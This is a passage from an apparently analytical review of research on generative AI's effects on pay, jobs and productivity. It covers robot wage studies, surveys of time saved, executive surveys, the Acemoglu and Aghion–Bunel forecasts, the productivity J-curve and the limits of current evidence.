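Pay usually changes more slowly than hiring. Many employers review salaries once a year and avoid cutting them outright. A three-year union agreement signed in early 2022 would still have set pay at the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. Employers can offer new recruits less right away, but researchers won't see this at firms that have stopped recruiting.

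Bargaining power also affects whether a fall in labor demand reduces pay or employment. Carbonara and Santarelli describe a model by Casey in which labor-saving technology causes lasting unemployment when workers have strong bargaining power but few ways to move into other work. With weaker bargaining power, the same technology could lower pay instead. Stable wages in a country with strong unions are therefore weak evidence that AI has had no effect there, unless employment is stable too.

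Freelancers have no such protection, which may be why their incomes fell so soon. Some employees' pay is also flexible. In the European survey, 72% of AI programmers received bonuses or other performance-based pay, compared with 26% of non-programmers. Changes in demand can reach AI programmers' pay faster, so a premium may appear well before any effect on other people's wages.

### What robots did to wages

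Researchers have had decades to look for an effect of robots on pay. In the best-known early estimate, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labor markets in the United States and found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced wages by 0.25–0.5%, or $125 to $250 a year for someone who earns $50,000.

Across the literature as a whole, however, Logchies and colleagues found no clear evidence of a sizeable effect on wages in the 52 studies they pooled. *Robots and wages* puts the average effect close to zero and not statistically significant, and Guarascio and colleagues also find a negligible effect. The three meta-analyses must share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but each team selected its studies separately.

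The two reviews differ somewhat on publication bias. Guarascio and colleagues find that negative wage effects were more likely to be published, but correcting for this barely changes their conclusion. *Robots and wages* finds little sign of bias overall, except in research on the United States, which is also the source of the best-known negative estimate. Anyone pooling studies of AI and pay should probably check whether American results differ from the rest, since much of the AI research is also American.

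An average effect near zero can also hide losses for particular groups. Acemoglu and colleagues (2025, *Journal of Labor Economics*) list several studies that found such losses. In Germany, for example, Dauth and colleagues found that robots lowered wages in manufacturing, while employment outside manufacturing grew in the same areas. AI could have similarly uneven effects.

The robot results are a poor guide to who would lose from AI, in pay as well as employment. *Robots & AI exposure and wage inequality* compares pay within occupations and finds less inequality where exposure to robots is high, especially among the lower-paid half of workers, but more inequality where exposure to AI is high, especially at the top. This doesn't prove that AI caused the inequality, because pay in professions such as law varied widely long before chatbots.

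## From time saved to firm and national output

AI's effect on jobs and pay depends partly on how much it raises firms' output, and a large gain on one task can become a much smaller gain in a firm's output. Suppose an employee spends two hours of a 40-hour week on emails, and a chatbot cuts that time by 40%. The employee saves 48 minutes, or 2% of the week. If a quarter of the staff save this much and the rest save nothing, the firm saves 0.5% of its hours. The firm produces more only if employees fill those hours with useful work and customers want the result.

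The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) lists similar factors for predicting AI's effect on productivity: the share of the economy where AI is useful, the size of the gain there, and complements and bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a step that limits all the others. If a lawyer only has time to approve ten contracts a week, drafting contracts faster won't increase the number approved.

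### How many hours AI saves

The most cited American figures on time saved come from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), who used the Real-Time Population Survey in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. In November 2024 they reminded AI users of their hours worked in the previous week and asked how many more hours the same work would have taken without generative AI. About a third said an hour or less, and a fifth said four hours or more. The average saving among users was 5.4% of working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Counting non-users as saving no time, they estimated the saving at 1.4% of all hours worked in the economy.

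The 5.4% measures how much time people believe they saved, because respondents had to guess how their week would have gone without AI. Developers in METR's first trial made similar estimates and were very wrong.

The ILO describes the 1.4% figure for the United States as hours "assisted" by AI, but it measures time saved. Bick and colleagues estimate that people spend between 1.3% and 5.4% of all hours using AI. Time saved rises from 1.41% of hours in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.17% in the second quarter of 2026 in Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives a starting value of 1.6%, which matches the first quarter of 2025 better than the start of the series.

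Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, and report that generative AI saved 1.4% of working time across the whole workforce. That is the average saving of 3.8% among people who had used AI for work in the past week, multiplied by their 37.4% share of workers. The abstract states that 51.8% of workers use generative AI for work and that it reduces working time by 3.8%. Multiplying those two figures gives 2.0%, which is too high because the 51.8% includes everyone who had ever used AI for work.

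The American paper describes the 5.4% as the average time saved by people who use generative AI for work. They made up 26% of workers, so the average saving across all workers is also 1.4% (5.4% × 26%). The Korean average is the same because a larger share of workers use generative AI there, but each user saves less time.

Time savings varied widely among users. About half of the Korean users reported little or no change in their working time, while a small group reported savings of more than 20%. A single task typically accounted for about 70% of a user's total saving. People saved most on problem-solving and data analysis, at 11.8% of the time those tasks took. Ten of the 156 tasks with enough responses took longer with AI, mainly ones that involved physical coordination or customer complaints.

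### From hours to potential output

Bick and colleagues convert hours saved into output with a standard model of production:

gain in output ≈ labor's share of production costs × (wage-weighted hours saved / wage-weighted hours worked)

They weight hours by wages because the model assumes that a worker who earns twice as much produces twice as much per hour. AI users earn more than average, so the weighting raises the saving from 1.4% to 1.9%. They then multiply this by labor's share (0.57, from Acemoglu's forecast) because extra hours of work don't come with extra machines or buildings. This gives a potential gain of 1.1%.

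| Step | US figure, late 2024 | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved by users | 5.4% | Users' guesses about a week without AI |
| Hours saved by all workers | 1.4% | The same guesses, with zero for non-users |
| The same, weighted by wages | 1.9% | Assumption that pay reflects what people produce |
| Potential gain in output | 1.1% | Assumptions that people spend all the saved time producing and that capital stays the same |

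The team also calculated how much AI must raise output per hour of use for these figures to be consistent. They estimate that workers spend 5.7% of wage-weighted hours using AI, which implies a 33% gain in output in each of those hours. This is close to the 27% average gain they report across several randomized experiments.

The match is less precise than it looks because the survey shows only that people spend between 1.3% and 5.4% of all hours using AI. If that use saves 1.4% of all hours, the gain per hour of use could be from 26% to 108%.

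The calculation helps explain why large gains in experiments are hard to find in national statistics. A 33% gain applied to 5.7% of hours and scaled by labor's share comes to 1.1%. Nearly all of the reduction occurs because people use AI for a small part of their work, even before accounting for any saved time that is wasted.

By the same method, the 2.17% saving reported for mid-2026 would imply a potential gain of about 1.7%, if the wage pattern among users hasn't changed. The increase since late 2024 would then amount to about 0.4 percentage points of productivity growth a year. This estimate is rough and excludes benefits other than time saved, such as better products or tasks nobody would have attempted without AI.

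### Where the saved time goes

Saved time raises output only if people use it to produce something. Bick and colleagues warn that employees may finish early without telling their employer and spend the remaining time on leisure. In the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), they add that this would make workers better off but wouldn't raise productivity.

Suh and Oh examined whether the time workers save with AI leads to more output. They asked AI users to set their output before AI at 100 and say what it was now. Time saved had almost no correlation with the change in output (0.008). The share of work time that users spent on breaks and idling rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh conclude that workers have taken the gains mainly as leisure on the job.

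The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose AI speeds up two people equally. One writes the usual ten reports in 36 hours instead of 40, and the other keeps working 40 hours and writes eleven. The first reports a 10% time saving and no extra output, while the second reports no time saving and 10% more output. Time saved and output would then be negatively correlated, even though one of them turned the whole gain into output.

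The increase in leisure is more direct evidence, but it doesn't account for all the time saved. Users saved 3.8% of their active working hours, which is over 3% of their total time at work unless they were already idle for more than a fifth of the workday. Leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, less than half of that. The rest of the time saved may have gone into other tasks or shorter days.

Another odd result is that 36.1% of users said their output had fallen, and about 40% of them blamed their own inexperience with AI. They may be right, but some may have misunderstood the question, since people don't usually keep using a tool that makes them produce less.

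The ILO nevertheless treats the Korean study as part of a wider pattern in which gains are large in single tasks but don't appear in measured output, pay or working hours. It calls this an "aggregation paradox", a term from a 2026 ILO paper by Chan and Shedania. The ILO also cites Danish workers who report saving about 3% of their hours, although the registers show no change in their hours or earnings. This is consistent with workers filling the saved time with other tasks or leisure, but data on hours and earnings can't show whether they produced more.

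Other studies in the ILO's brief suggest how teams can lose gains from AI. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers with an AI assistant spent more time coding and less on project management. Song and colleagues found that when AI led people to contribute more code, teams spent more effort discussing and coordinating it. The ILO adds that many smaller firms don't measure performance well enough to notice saved time or find a use for it.

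Jiang, Park and colleagues, however, found that people in occupations more exposed to generative AI worked longer and had less leisure after ChatGPT's release. They used about 250,000 diaries from the American Time Use Survey, covering 2004 to 2023. The diaries end only 13 months after the release, and the researchers measured exposure instead of actual use, so other changes in office work could explain the result. The finding is also compatible with the Korean one, since someone can take longer breaks and still leave the office later.

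It's probably too early to say that most of the saved time becomes leisure. But the evidence shows that multiplying hours saved by output per hour gives an upper limit on what those savings add to output, and some of that potential output clearly isn't produced.

### What executives report

Senior managers should have noticed if workers' time savings had already transformed their firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The American, British and German central banks and an Australian university ran it between November 2025 and January 2026. They did not pay respondents, which discourages people from posing as executives, a serious problem in paid surveys of managers.

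In the paper's March 2026 revision, more than 90% of executives saw no effect of AI on their firm's employment in the past three years, and 89% saw none on its productivity, which the survey defines as sales per employee. Both shares are higher than the ILO's figure of over 80%.

The executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. About half of the predicted productivity gain would come from having fewer employees. American executives predict the largest productivity gain, at 2.25%. American employees who answered the same questions expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

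Even the American forecast amounts to only about 0.75% a year. Executives also can't easily separate a small effect of AI from everything else that changes sales. If a firm's sales per employee rose 8% over three years because of inflation, new customers and AI together, a manager would have trouble telling whether AI contributed one percentage point or none. Some executives who answered "no effect" may have had an effect too small to notice.

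*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller American survey of nearly 750 financial executives about how AI had changed their firms' productivity, revenue and employment. On average, they put the productivity gain for 2025 at 1.8%. But the changes in revenue and employment that they attributed to AI implied smaller productivity gains, of about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

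Baslandze and colleagues think revenue probably takes time to catch up and may not yet reflect improvements in quality. Alternatively, executives may overestimate the gain when asked about it directly, as the developers in METR's trial did. The same executives estimated both figures, so we can't tell from the survey which is right.

The two surveys' findings can both be true, because the average gain can be small and positive even when most firms see no effect. For example, if 89% of firms gained nothing and the other 11% gained 5%, the average gain would be 0.55%.

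### Firms that invest in AI skills

Studies that compare firms tend to find larger effects. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measured AI investment by the number of employees with AI skills, from machine learning to generative AI and agents. They found that AI investment was associated with faster productivity growth in recent years but not in the previous decade.

Babina summarizes the research, which uses 15 years of data on American public companies. Firms whose AI investment was one standard deviation higher had productivity growth about one percentage point higher per year from 2018 to 2024. The headline of Long (2026), *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point*, leaves out the standard deviation, so a reader could think that any firm that invests more gets an extra point.

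Babina and colleagues attribute the gains to organization capital, the lasting knowledge built into a firm's systems, data and ways of working. A law firm that turns its old contracts into a system for drafting new ones is building organization capital. If its lawyers only paste questions into a chatbot, the firm keeps very little of what they learn when they leave. The gains came from AI jobs that build such knowledge and took several years to appear.

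This result is compatible with the executive survey because the two studies cover different firms and measure different things. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 firms employ many AI specialists and their productivity grows one point a year faster as a result, while the other 950 see no effect. In a survey, 95% of firms would report no effect, but a comparison between the two groups would show a one-point advantage. Averaged over all firms, the effect would be 0.05 points a year. If the 50 firms were large and accounted for 30% of the economy, the effect weighted by firm size would be 0.3 points.

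The studies also measure different things. Executives report what they think AI did, while Babina and colleagues estimate a statistical association using a count of AI specialists. That count misses firms that only buy AI subscriptions. Well-run firms may also both hire AI specialists and improve faster for other reasons, so the one-point advantage may not be entirely due to AI.

Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026) tried to deal with this problem in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* by comparing changes at Italian firms that had adopted AI with changes at firms that hadn't. Labor productivity and profitability rose at adopters relative to non-adopters. Adopters' total employment didn't change detectably, but they employed more white-collar and fewer blue-collar workers.

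It isn't clear how much of this is due to AI as most people understand the term. The survey, from the third quarter of 2024, gave cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI, alongside predictive and generative systems. A factory that installed robots could therefore count as an AI adopter, which might explain why blue-collar employment fell.

Studies differ on how AI raises productivity in firms. Ropele and Tagliabracci cite research on European firms by Aldasoro and colleagues, who attribute the gains to capital deepening, meaning more equipment and other capital per worker. Baslandze and colleagues find that capital deepening explains only a small part of the gains at American firms, where much of the AI spending goes on subscriptions that accountants treat as running costs. The difference matters because when a firm produces more only by buying more equipment, the cost of that equipment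 offsets much of the gain.

### One formula and a tenfold gap

Forecasters usually skip the firm and go straight from tasks to the whole economy. Acemoglu does this with Hulten's theorem, which applies to small changes in an efficient economy. Under the theorem, a productivity gain in one activity raises national total factor productivity (TFP) by the size of the gain times the activity's share of GDP. If an activity makes up 5% of GDP and becomes 10% more productive, TFP rises by 0.5%.

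Aghion and Bunel used the same formula in 2024 but got a result about ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out their inputs:

TFP gain = share of GDP from exposed tasks × share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate × average cost saving × labor's share of value added

The last input is needed because the cost saving applies only to labor. The final column of the table gives Acemoglu's result with only one of his inputs replaced by Aghion and Bunel's.

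| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with this input replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 1.99% |
| Share of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.44% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.98% |
| Labor's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.71% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **10.3** | |

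The share of exposed tasks accounts for 47% of the gap, more than any other input, when measured on a logarithmic scale so that the four contributions add up. The share of tasks worth automating accounts for another third, and the cost saving for 17%. Of these inputs, productivity experiments can measure only the cost saving, so even a perfect meta-analysis of them would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

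Exposure is another input that researchers measure badly. In Eloundou and colleagues' study, the average occupation's exposure score roughly triples from the narrowest definition to the broadest, which is about the same ratio as between Acemoglu's 20% and Aghion and Bunel's 60%.

Aghion and Bunel are less certain than the single figure of 6.8% suggests. According to Baslandze and colleagues, Aghion and Bunel's estimates from this method range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. The low end matches Acemoglu's forecast. Aghion and Bunel also used a second method, based on past technological revolutions, which gave 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

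Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of the economy's work for which people will use AI within ten years. That share is 4.6% with Acemoglu's inputs and 30% with Aghion and Bunel's. Survey data provide a partial check. Bick and colleagues estimated that American workers were already using AI for 5.7% of wage-weighted hours in late 2024. The unweighted share of hours rose from 4.1% to 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog.

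On this measure, actual use passed Acemoglu's ten-year figure within about two years of ChatGPT's release, though it remains far below Aghion and Bunel's. But hours of use aren't quite the same as the share of tasks. If AI cuts a report from a day's work to five minutes, the survey records only the five minutes. Some recorded hours also go to experiments that save no time.

A 2026 paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues shows how far the answer can move as the inputs change. The MIT Stone Center puts their scenarios through a similar formula, with gains accumulating over six years, to 2030:

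| Scenario | Tasks affected | Share of uses where AI spreads | Fall in unit cost (log scale) | Labor share | TFP gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.2% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 14.4% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast. Its cost saving of about 26% (a fall of 0.30 on the log scale) and its other inputs are similar to his, but the gain arrives in six years instead of ten. In the two larger scenarios, the scenario paper's full model gives gains of 3.1% and 13.4%, slightly smaller than those from this formula.

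Forecasts also differ in what they measure. Yotzov and colleagues contrast Acemoglu's 0.66% with Briggs and Kodnani's forecast that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. The second figure is for labor productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment, so not all of the gap reflects disagreement about AI.

The formula counts the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply but leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more. Carollo and colleagues note that AI tools already seem to be speeding up research and development, which could raise productivity growth for years. Acemoglu's number is therefore a forecast for one channel, not an upper limit on AI's total effect.

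### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity can fall at first even when a new technology is working. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021, and *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) applies it to AI. Firms have to reorganize work, train people and clean up data before they can get much out of a general-purpose technology. That effort builds something valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output.

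Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a day. It moves five of them to redesigning the production process around AI. Measured output falls to 95 units a day with the same number of employees, so measured labor productivity drops by 5%, even though the five are doing useful work. A year later they return to production, and the firm makes 110 units a day. Measured productivity is now 10% above where it started and almost 16% above its low point.

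Total factor productivity is misleading in both years because statisticians don't count the new process as an output in the first year or as an input in the second. In the second year, they therefore credit the whole increase to efficiency, although part of it is a return on the earlier investment.

This account fits the slow gains that Babina and colleagues found, and the reports of Korean users who blamed lower output on inexperience. McElheran (2025), in research on industrial AI, also warns that adopting a technology doesn't guarantee productivity gains, particularly in the short run.

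The J-curve is a reasonable explanation for a delay, but it can also be used to explain away any disappointing figure. A firm that wasted its money on AI looks like one at the bottom of the curve. To tell them apart, researchers need to show that firms are building new processes and skills, and that firms that build more of them do better later. Babina and colleagues offer some of this evidence for public companies that employ AI specialists, but there is much less evidence for the far larger number of firms that only buy subscriptions.

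### What national statistics show

American productivity growth has picked up. In an essay for EIG, a Washington research organization, Syverson (2026) describes an acceleration from 1.5% to 2.2% a year. TD Economics reports a larger one, from 1% a year in the decade before the pandemic to 2.6% over the past two years. The two accounts differ at least partly because they compare different periods.

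The Kansas City Fed points out that output per hour has climbed further above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, when generative AI tools became widely available. Syverson doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, because it began while AI investment was still small relative to the economy. Workers were also changing jobs and founding businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, which could have raised productivity by moving people to better firms.

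Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve similarly conclude that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small so far, though they expect large and lasting effects eventually. They think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. In a separate note, the Federal Reserve (2026) found limited signs in output and labor data of a broad transformation as of July, even though financial markets had reacted strongly to news about AI.

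Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, according to *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity at the economy-wide level’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It did find gains of around 30% in two specific uses. Both findings fit the survey arithmetic, since a 30% gain in a small share of working hours adds very little to overall productivity.

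If workers had turned every hour saved by AI into output, the growth in time savings since late 2024 would have added about 0.4 points a year, a little over half of the 0.7-point acceleration that Syverson describes. Some of the saved time went to leisure or other activities, so the actual contribution from time savings was probably smaller, and it came too late to explain how the acceleration began. But AI may well be contributing now, and Syverson argues that this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

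National accounts have no separate entry for AI, so they don't directly measure its effect on output. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, looked for indirect signs of that effect in data on American industries. Their baseline model links AI to higher productivity and lower use of inputs, but they stress that the measurement problems are serious. For example, a hospital's AI subscription is hard to separate from its other software, and a better diagnosis may not raise measured output.

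## Why reviewers call the evidence immature

Reviewers seldom claim this research has settled much. In *The Impact of AI on Labour Markets* (2026), the European Training Foundation, an EU agency, calls the empirical evidence "still scarce". The ILO considers the evidence on jobs "more limited and context specific" than the evidence on productivity. Equitable Growth describes current research as "wide-ranging, uncertain, and conflicting".

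Research on AI and work falls short of research on a common blood pressure drug in several ways. Drug researchers test the same pill that patients take today, measure its effect in the same units, and follow patients for years. Other teams repeat the trials on different kinds of patients and can often check the original data. The biggest problem for studies of AI and work is probably that the product keeps changing.

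### Old AI in new reviews

Researchers need time to arrange access to a workplace, run an experiment and write it up, and reviewers need more to find the paper and combine it with others. The table shows how old the AI behind three well-known results was when the ILO cited them in May 2026.

| Study | AI tested | Paper | Age of the AI in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, customer support | Assistant based on GPT-3 (2020) | 2023, in a journal 2025 | About 6 years |
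| Noy and Zhang, writing | ChatGPT (November 2022) | 2023 | 3.5 years |
| METR's first trial, coding | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and older (early 2025) | 2025 | About 15 months |

METR published unusually quickly. Alibaba gave its customer-service agents an AI assistant in early 2024, and the paper on the experiment came out in 2026. Reviewing the literature adds several more months. Maier and colleagues stopped searching for studies on December 5, 2025, and posted their meta-analysis in May 2026. At that pace, a review that includes the Alibaba experiment will describe AI that is well over two years old. Reviews should include old studies, but they often have few newer ones to compare them with.

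AI improved a lot in the 15 months between METR's trial and the ILO's brief. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the leading models gained 17 or 18 points in those 15 months. That gain is hard to translate into workplace effects, because an index point has no fixed value in time or money.

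Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tried to measure the economic value of better models directly. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did realistic tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. They worked without AI or with one of 13 LLMs of different ages, assigned at random. Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%.

Suppose the same rate applied to Noy and Zhang's writing tasks, where ChatGPT cut the time by 40%. A task that took 30 minutes by hand and 18 with the original ChatGPT would take about 13.5 with a model from May 2026, a saving of 55%.

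The 8% may be too high, however, because Merali estimated the trend by treating the people without AI as if they belonged to November 2022. The trend therefore partly reflects the difference between having AI and not having it, and a trend would appear even if all 13 models were equally good. When Merali instead related time to the computing power used to train each model, the effect was not statistically significant.

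On analytical tasks, people working alone scored an average of 3.5 out of 7 for quality. The AI's unedited answers improved as training compute increased, and those of the best models scored above 6. But people using AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, because they improved the weak models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse. An experiment with only one model would therefore have suggested that people improve AI's work or that they worsen it, depending on whether the model was weak or strong.

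By contrast, the first *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier experiment with 300 translators, found that a tenfold increase in training compute raised both speed (by 12.3%) and grades (by 0.18 standard deviations). Better models may therefore improve the quality of assisted work in some occupations but not others.

Newer models also change forecasts, though by less than one estimate implies. Merali put the 2025 results into Acemoglu's formula, projected them five years ahead, and got a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, roughly thirty times Acemoglu's 0.66%. The formula requires a cost saving, but Merali used a 175% rise in output per hour, which is a time saving of only 64%. Merali also assumes that firms will use AI for every exposed task, while Acemoglu assumes 23% of them. With a saving of 64% and Acemoglu's 23%, the gain is about 1.7%, or two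 to three times Acemoglu's forecast.

### Which findings could outlast the models

Findings about jobs can reverse from one generation of AI to the next. Equitable Growth compares research by Babina and colleagues, whose data cover 2010 to 2018, with research by Azar, Gine and Sanz-Espín on the period after ChatGPT's release. In the older data, firms outside the technology industry that invested in AI hired more junior workers and cut middle-management and senior roles. In the newer data, the share of junior positions shrank and the share of mid-level positions grew at firms more exposed to generative AI. The studies also used different measures, employees' AI skills in the first and an exposure score in the second, so it is unclear how much of the reversal is due to better AI.

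Results that depend on the AI's capability are the least likely to last. These include the size of the average productivity gain, METR's finding of a 19% slowdown and probably the pattern of who benefits most. For programmers, the early finding that novices gain most is already in doubt. The ILO cites a 2026 study of GitHub data in which Daniotti and colleagues found that experienced developers got most of the benefit and early-career developers had no significant gain. The average gain was only 2–4%.

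Results that depend on people or on the structure of a job should last longer. At Alibaba, identifying the customer's problem took about 8% of the time in a chat, so even a perfect tool for that step couldn't save more than that. People will probably still have trouble guessing how long a task would have taken without AI, even when models improve.

But an agent that handled the entire chat would remove the 8% limit, and reviewers know very little about agents that work with little supervision. Maier and colleagues list them among the subjects that still need research, and the main meta-analyses exclude experiments on AI working alone. Merali's experiment included tasks that require tools, such as making a project chart and emailing it. AI raised total earnings by $0.34 a minute on these tasks, a gain that could have been due to chance, compared with $1.58 on analytical tasks. But the participants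 had only a text chatbot with limited access to tools, so the experiment may understate what current AI can do, as Merali acknowledges.

METR's second trial showed that agents are also harder to study. If an agent finishes a report overnight, it makes little sense to ask how much the agent sped up the employee.

### Short studies that outsiders can't repeat

Most of the experiments are short. Seven of the ten learning studies that Maier and colleagues pooled lasted less than ten weeks. The OECD names long-term effects on businesses as a research gap. If firms take years to reorganize around a new technology, as the J-curve implies, short studies will miss part of the effect.

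Official statistics cover longer periods but arrive late. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, an essay by Goldschlag for the research organization EIG, gives the example of the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey. The 2023 survey covered AI use from 2020 to 2022, and the Bureau released the results in fall 2024. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the data included only about the first month after its release.

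Many samples are also unusual. Merali recruited most participants through the online platform Prolific and screened out about 90% of applicants. This is a sensible way to find competent professionals, but those who pass may differ from professionals in an ordinary office. Even in the Census Bureau's biweekly business survey, which starts from a nationally representative sample, only 10 to 15% of the firms contacted respond.

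Replication matters because results can depend on the data, as the conflicting studies of remote work and junior hiring show. Outsiders can't check most findings of this kind, because the payroll records and chatbot logs belong to private companies. Goldschlag adds that a company can stop publishing its statistics when they are no longer profitable. Maier and colleagues, by contrast, registered their plans in advance and put their data online.

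### Missing firms, countries and workplaces

Small firms get little attention. *AI and the Economy*, a review of research on small and medium-sized firms, reports few studies of mature adoption or of differences between industries. AI may affect small firms differently from large ones. For example, if AI saves the bookkeeper at a four-person shop a fifth of their time, the shop is unlikely to reduce its headcount, because it can't easily cut a fifth of a job.

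For poorer countries, researchers have mostly estimated exposure, meaning the work AI could affect. *Disruption without dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) covers 135 countries with about two thirds of the world's employment, but it too estimates exposure, based on the tasks workers do and the digital infrastructure in each country. The European Training Foundation notes that low-income countries have the lowest risk of full automation but often lack the electricity, internet access and digital skills needed to benefit from AI. Experiments such as those in Kenya and Argentina are still rare.

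A review can cover many studies and still find little evidence on its subject. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Vietnamese Economy* (Rashidghalam, Heshmati-Kim and Heshmati, 2026) reviews 56 studies but describes systematic evidence for Vietnam as scarce. Some of the studies are about other countries, and others are about distant subjects such as aquaculture and AI consciousness. Many of the Vietnamese studies concern attitudes and adoption, such as how medical students feel about AI or why personnel departments decide to use it. The review also notes that existing studies rely heavily on surveys taken at a single point in time, which can't show what changed after a firm adopted AI.

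Public services are nearly absent from the field experiments, and none of the five that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tabulate took place in one. The Annual Business Survey samples only businesses, so it doesn't cover them either. The experiments' results may not carry over to a tax office or a public hospital, because these can't sell more when their staff work faster and may use the time to shorten waiting lists.

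The evidence on skill loss comes almost entirely from students. Maier and colleagues pooled exams that measure whether beginners learn a skill, but employers may worry that experienced staff will lose skills they already have. Maier and colleagues call for studies that follow experienced developers long enough to see whether this happens.

Experiments on individuals can also miss effects on teams. The ILO cites research in which AI suggestions made people's ideas more alike. If ten designers each produce a better proposal but the proposals are all similar, grading them one by one will show a gain, even though the client has less variety to choose from.

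Spillovers between firms are even harder to measure, and Poquiz and Hampton list them among the unexplored questions. Suppose two firms each sell 100 units, and one adopts AI and takes 10 sales from the other. A researcher who compares them will find the adopter 22% ahead (110 against 90), but total sales haven't changed. The comparison can also understate AI's benefit, if the second firm learns from the first and improves without buying any AI.

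### Who runs and pays for the studies

AI companies produce much of this evidence. OpenAI researchers helped create the most widely used exposure scores, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish analyses of how people use their chatbots. Microsoft researchers have scored occupations using conversations with the company's assistant. Google economists attribute the decline in junior job advertisements to interest rates.

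The findings may still be correct, and the direction of any bias isn't obvious. A company that sells AI may benefit from evidence of large productivity gains but not from evidence of large job losses. Access matters as well as money, since academics usually need a company's permission to study its usage logs.

Reviewers could test for such a bias by comparing company-run studies with independent ones, but the main meta-analyses of productivity don't. Maier and colleagues checked whether six characteristics, including the programming language and the AI tool, explain the differences between results, but they didn't check who funded the studies. With only 16 productivity results, they might not have found a difference anyway. Coupé and Wu didn't include funding in their model either. Equitable Growth's database of AI research does let readers separate industry studies from academic ones.

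### What it means when researchers find no effect

Carbonara and Santarelli offer several explanations for the lack of clear effects on jobs. AI may be changing work only gradually, or it may be too early to see the effects. Adoption may be too uneven to support general conclusions, or the measures may be too crude to isolate AI's effects.

The last possibility is partly a matter of arithmetic. Researchers usually want a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the standard 5% significance level. For that, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error:

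smallest effect usually detected ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.84 makes sure that the estimate clears it four times out of five.

Suppose a researcher compares 100 firms that use AI with 100 that don't, and growth in output per worker has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across firms. The standard error of the difference is 20 × √(2/100), or 2.8 points, so the study will usually detect an effect only if it is at least 7.9 points. Detecting a one-point effect would require about 6,300 firms in each group.

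The same formula shows that some real comparisons have little power to detect effects. The standard errors in the last three rows are calculated from the published confidence intervals or *p*-values.

| Comparison | Estimate | Standard error | Smallest effect usually detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three company trials of a coding assistant | 26% more tasks | 10.3 points | 29% |
| Pooled coding studies in companies | *g* = 0.19 | 0.25 | *g* = 0.70 |
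| Pooled exams without AI, after studying with it | *g* = −0.06 | 0.15 | *g* = 0.43 |
| Young workers in the American Community Survey | 2.2-point shortfall | 1.7 points | 4.7 points |

If the coding assistant had raised output by 10%, the three trials, with 4,867 developers in total, would have found a significant effect only about one time in six. The pooled coding studies in companies would usually miss any effect much smaller than the 0.73 found in laboratories. The lack of a significant gain in companies is therefore weak evidence that there was no gain. The exam results also do not rule out a moderate loss of learning.

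Despite their weaknesses, the surveys can detect large effects. The American Community Survey would almost certainly have detected a gap of 13 points, the size found in the payroll data for the same years. According to Goldschlag, more than 95% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not affected their employment, and the rest were split about equally between increases and decreases. If AI had already eliminated a tenth of all jobs, these surveys would have shown it. The evidence rules out very large average effects so far, but it can't distinguish a small effect from none.

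It may still be too early to see AI's economic effects, but this explanation should eventually be testable. If the effects take time, they should appear first in the firms that adopted AI earliest and grow as those firms gain experience. If firms that adopted AI in 2023 still look like other firms in 2030, it would be hard to keep attributing the lack of effects to delay.

### Acting before the evidence is in

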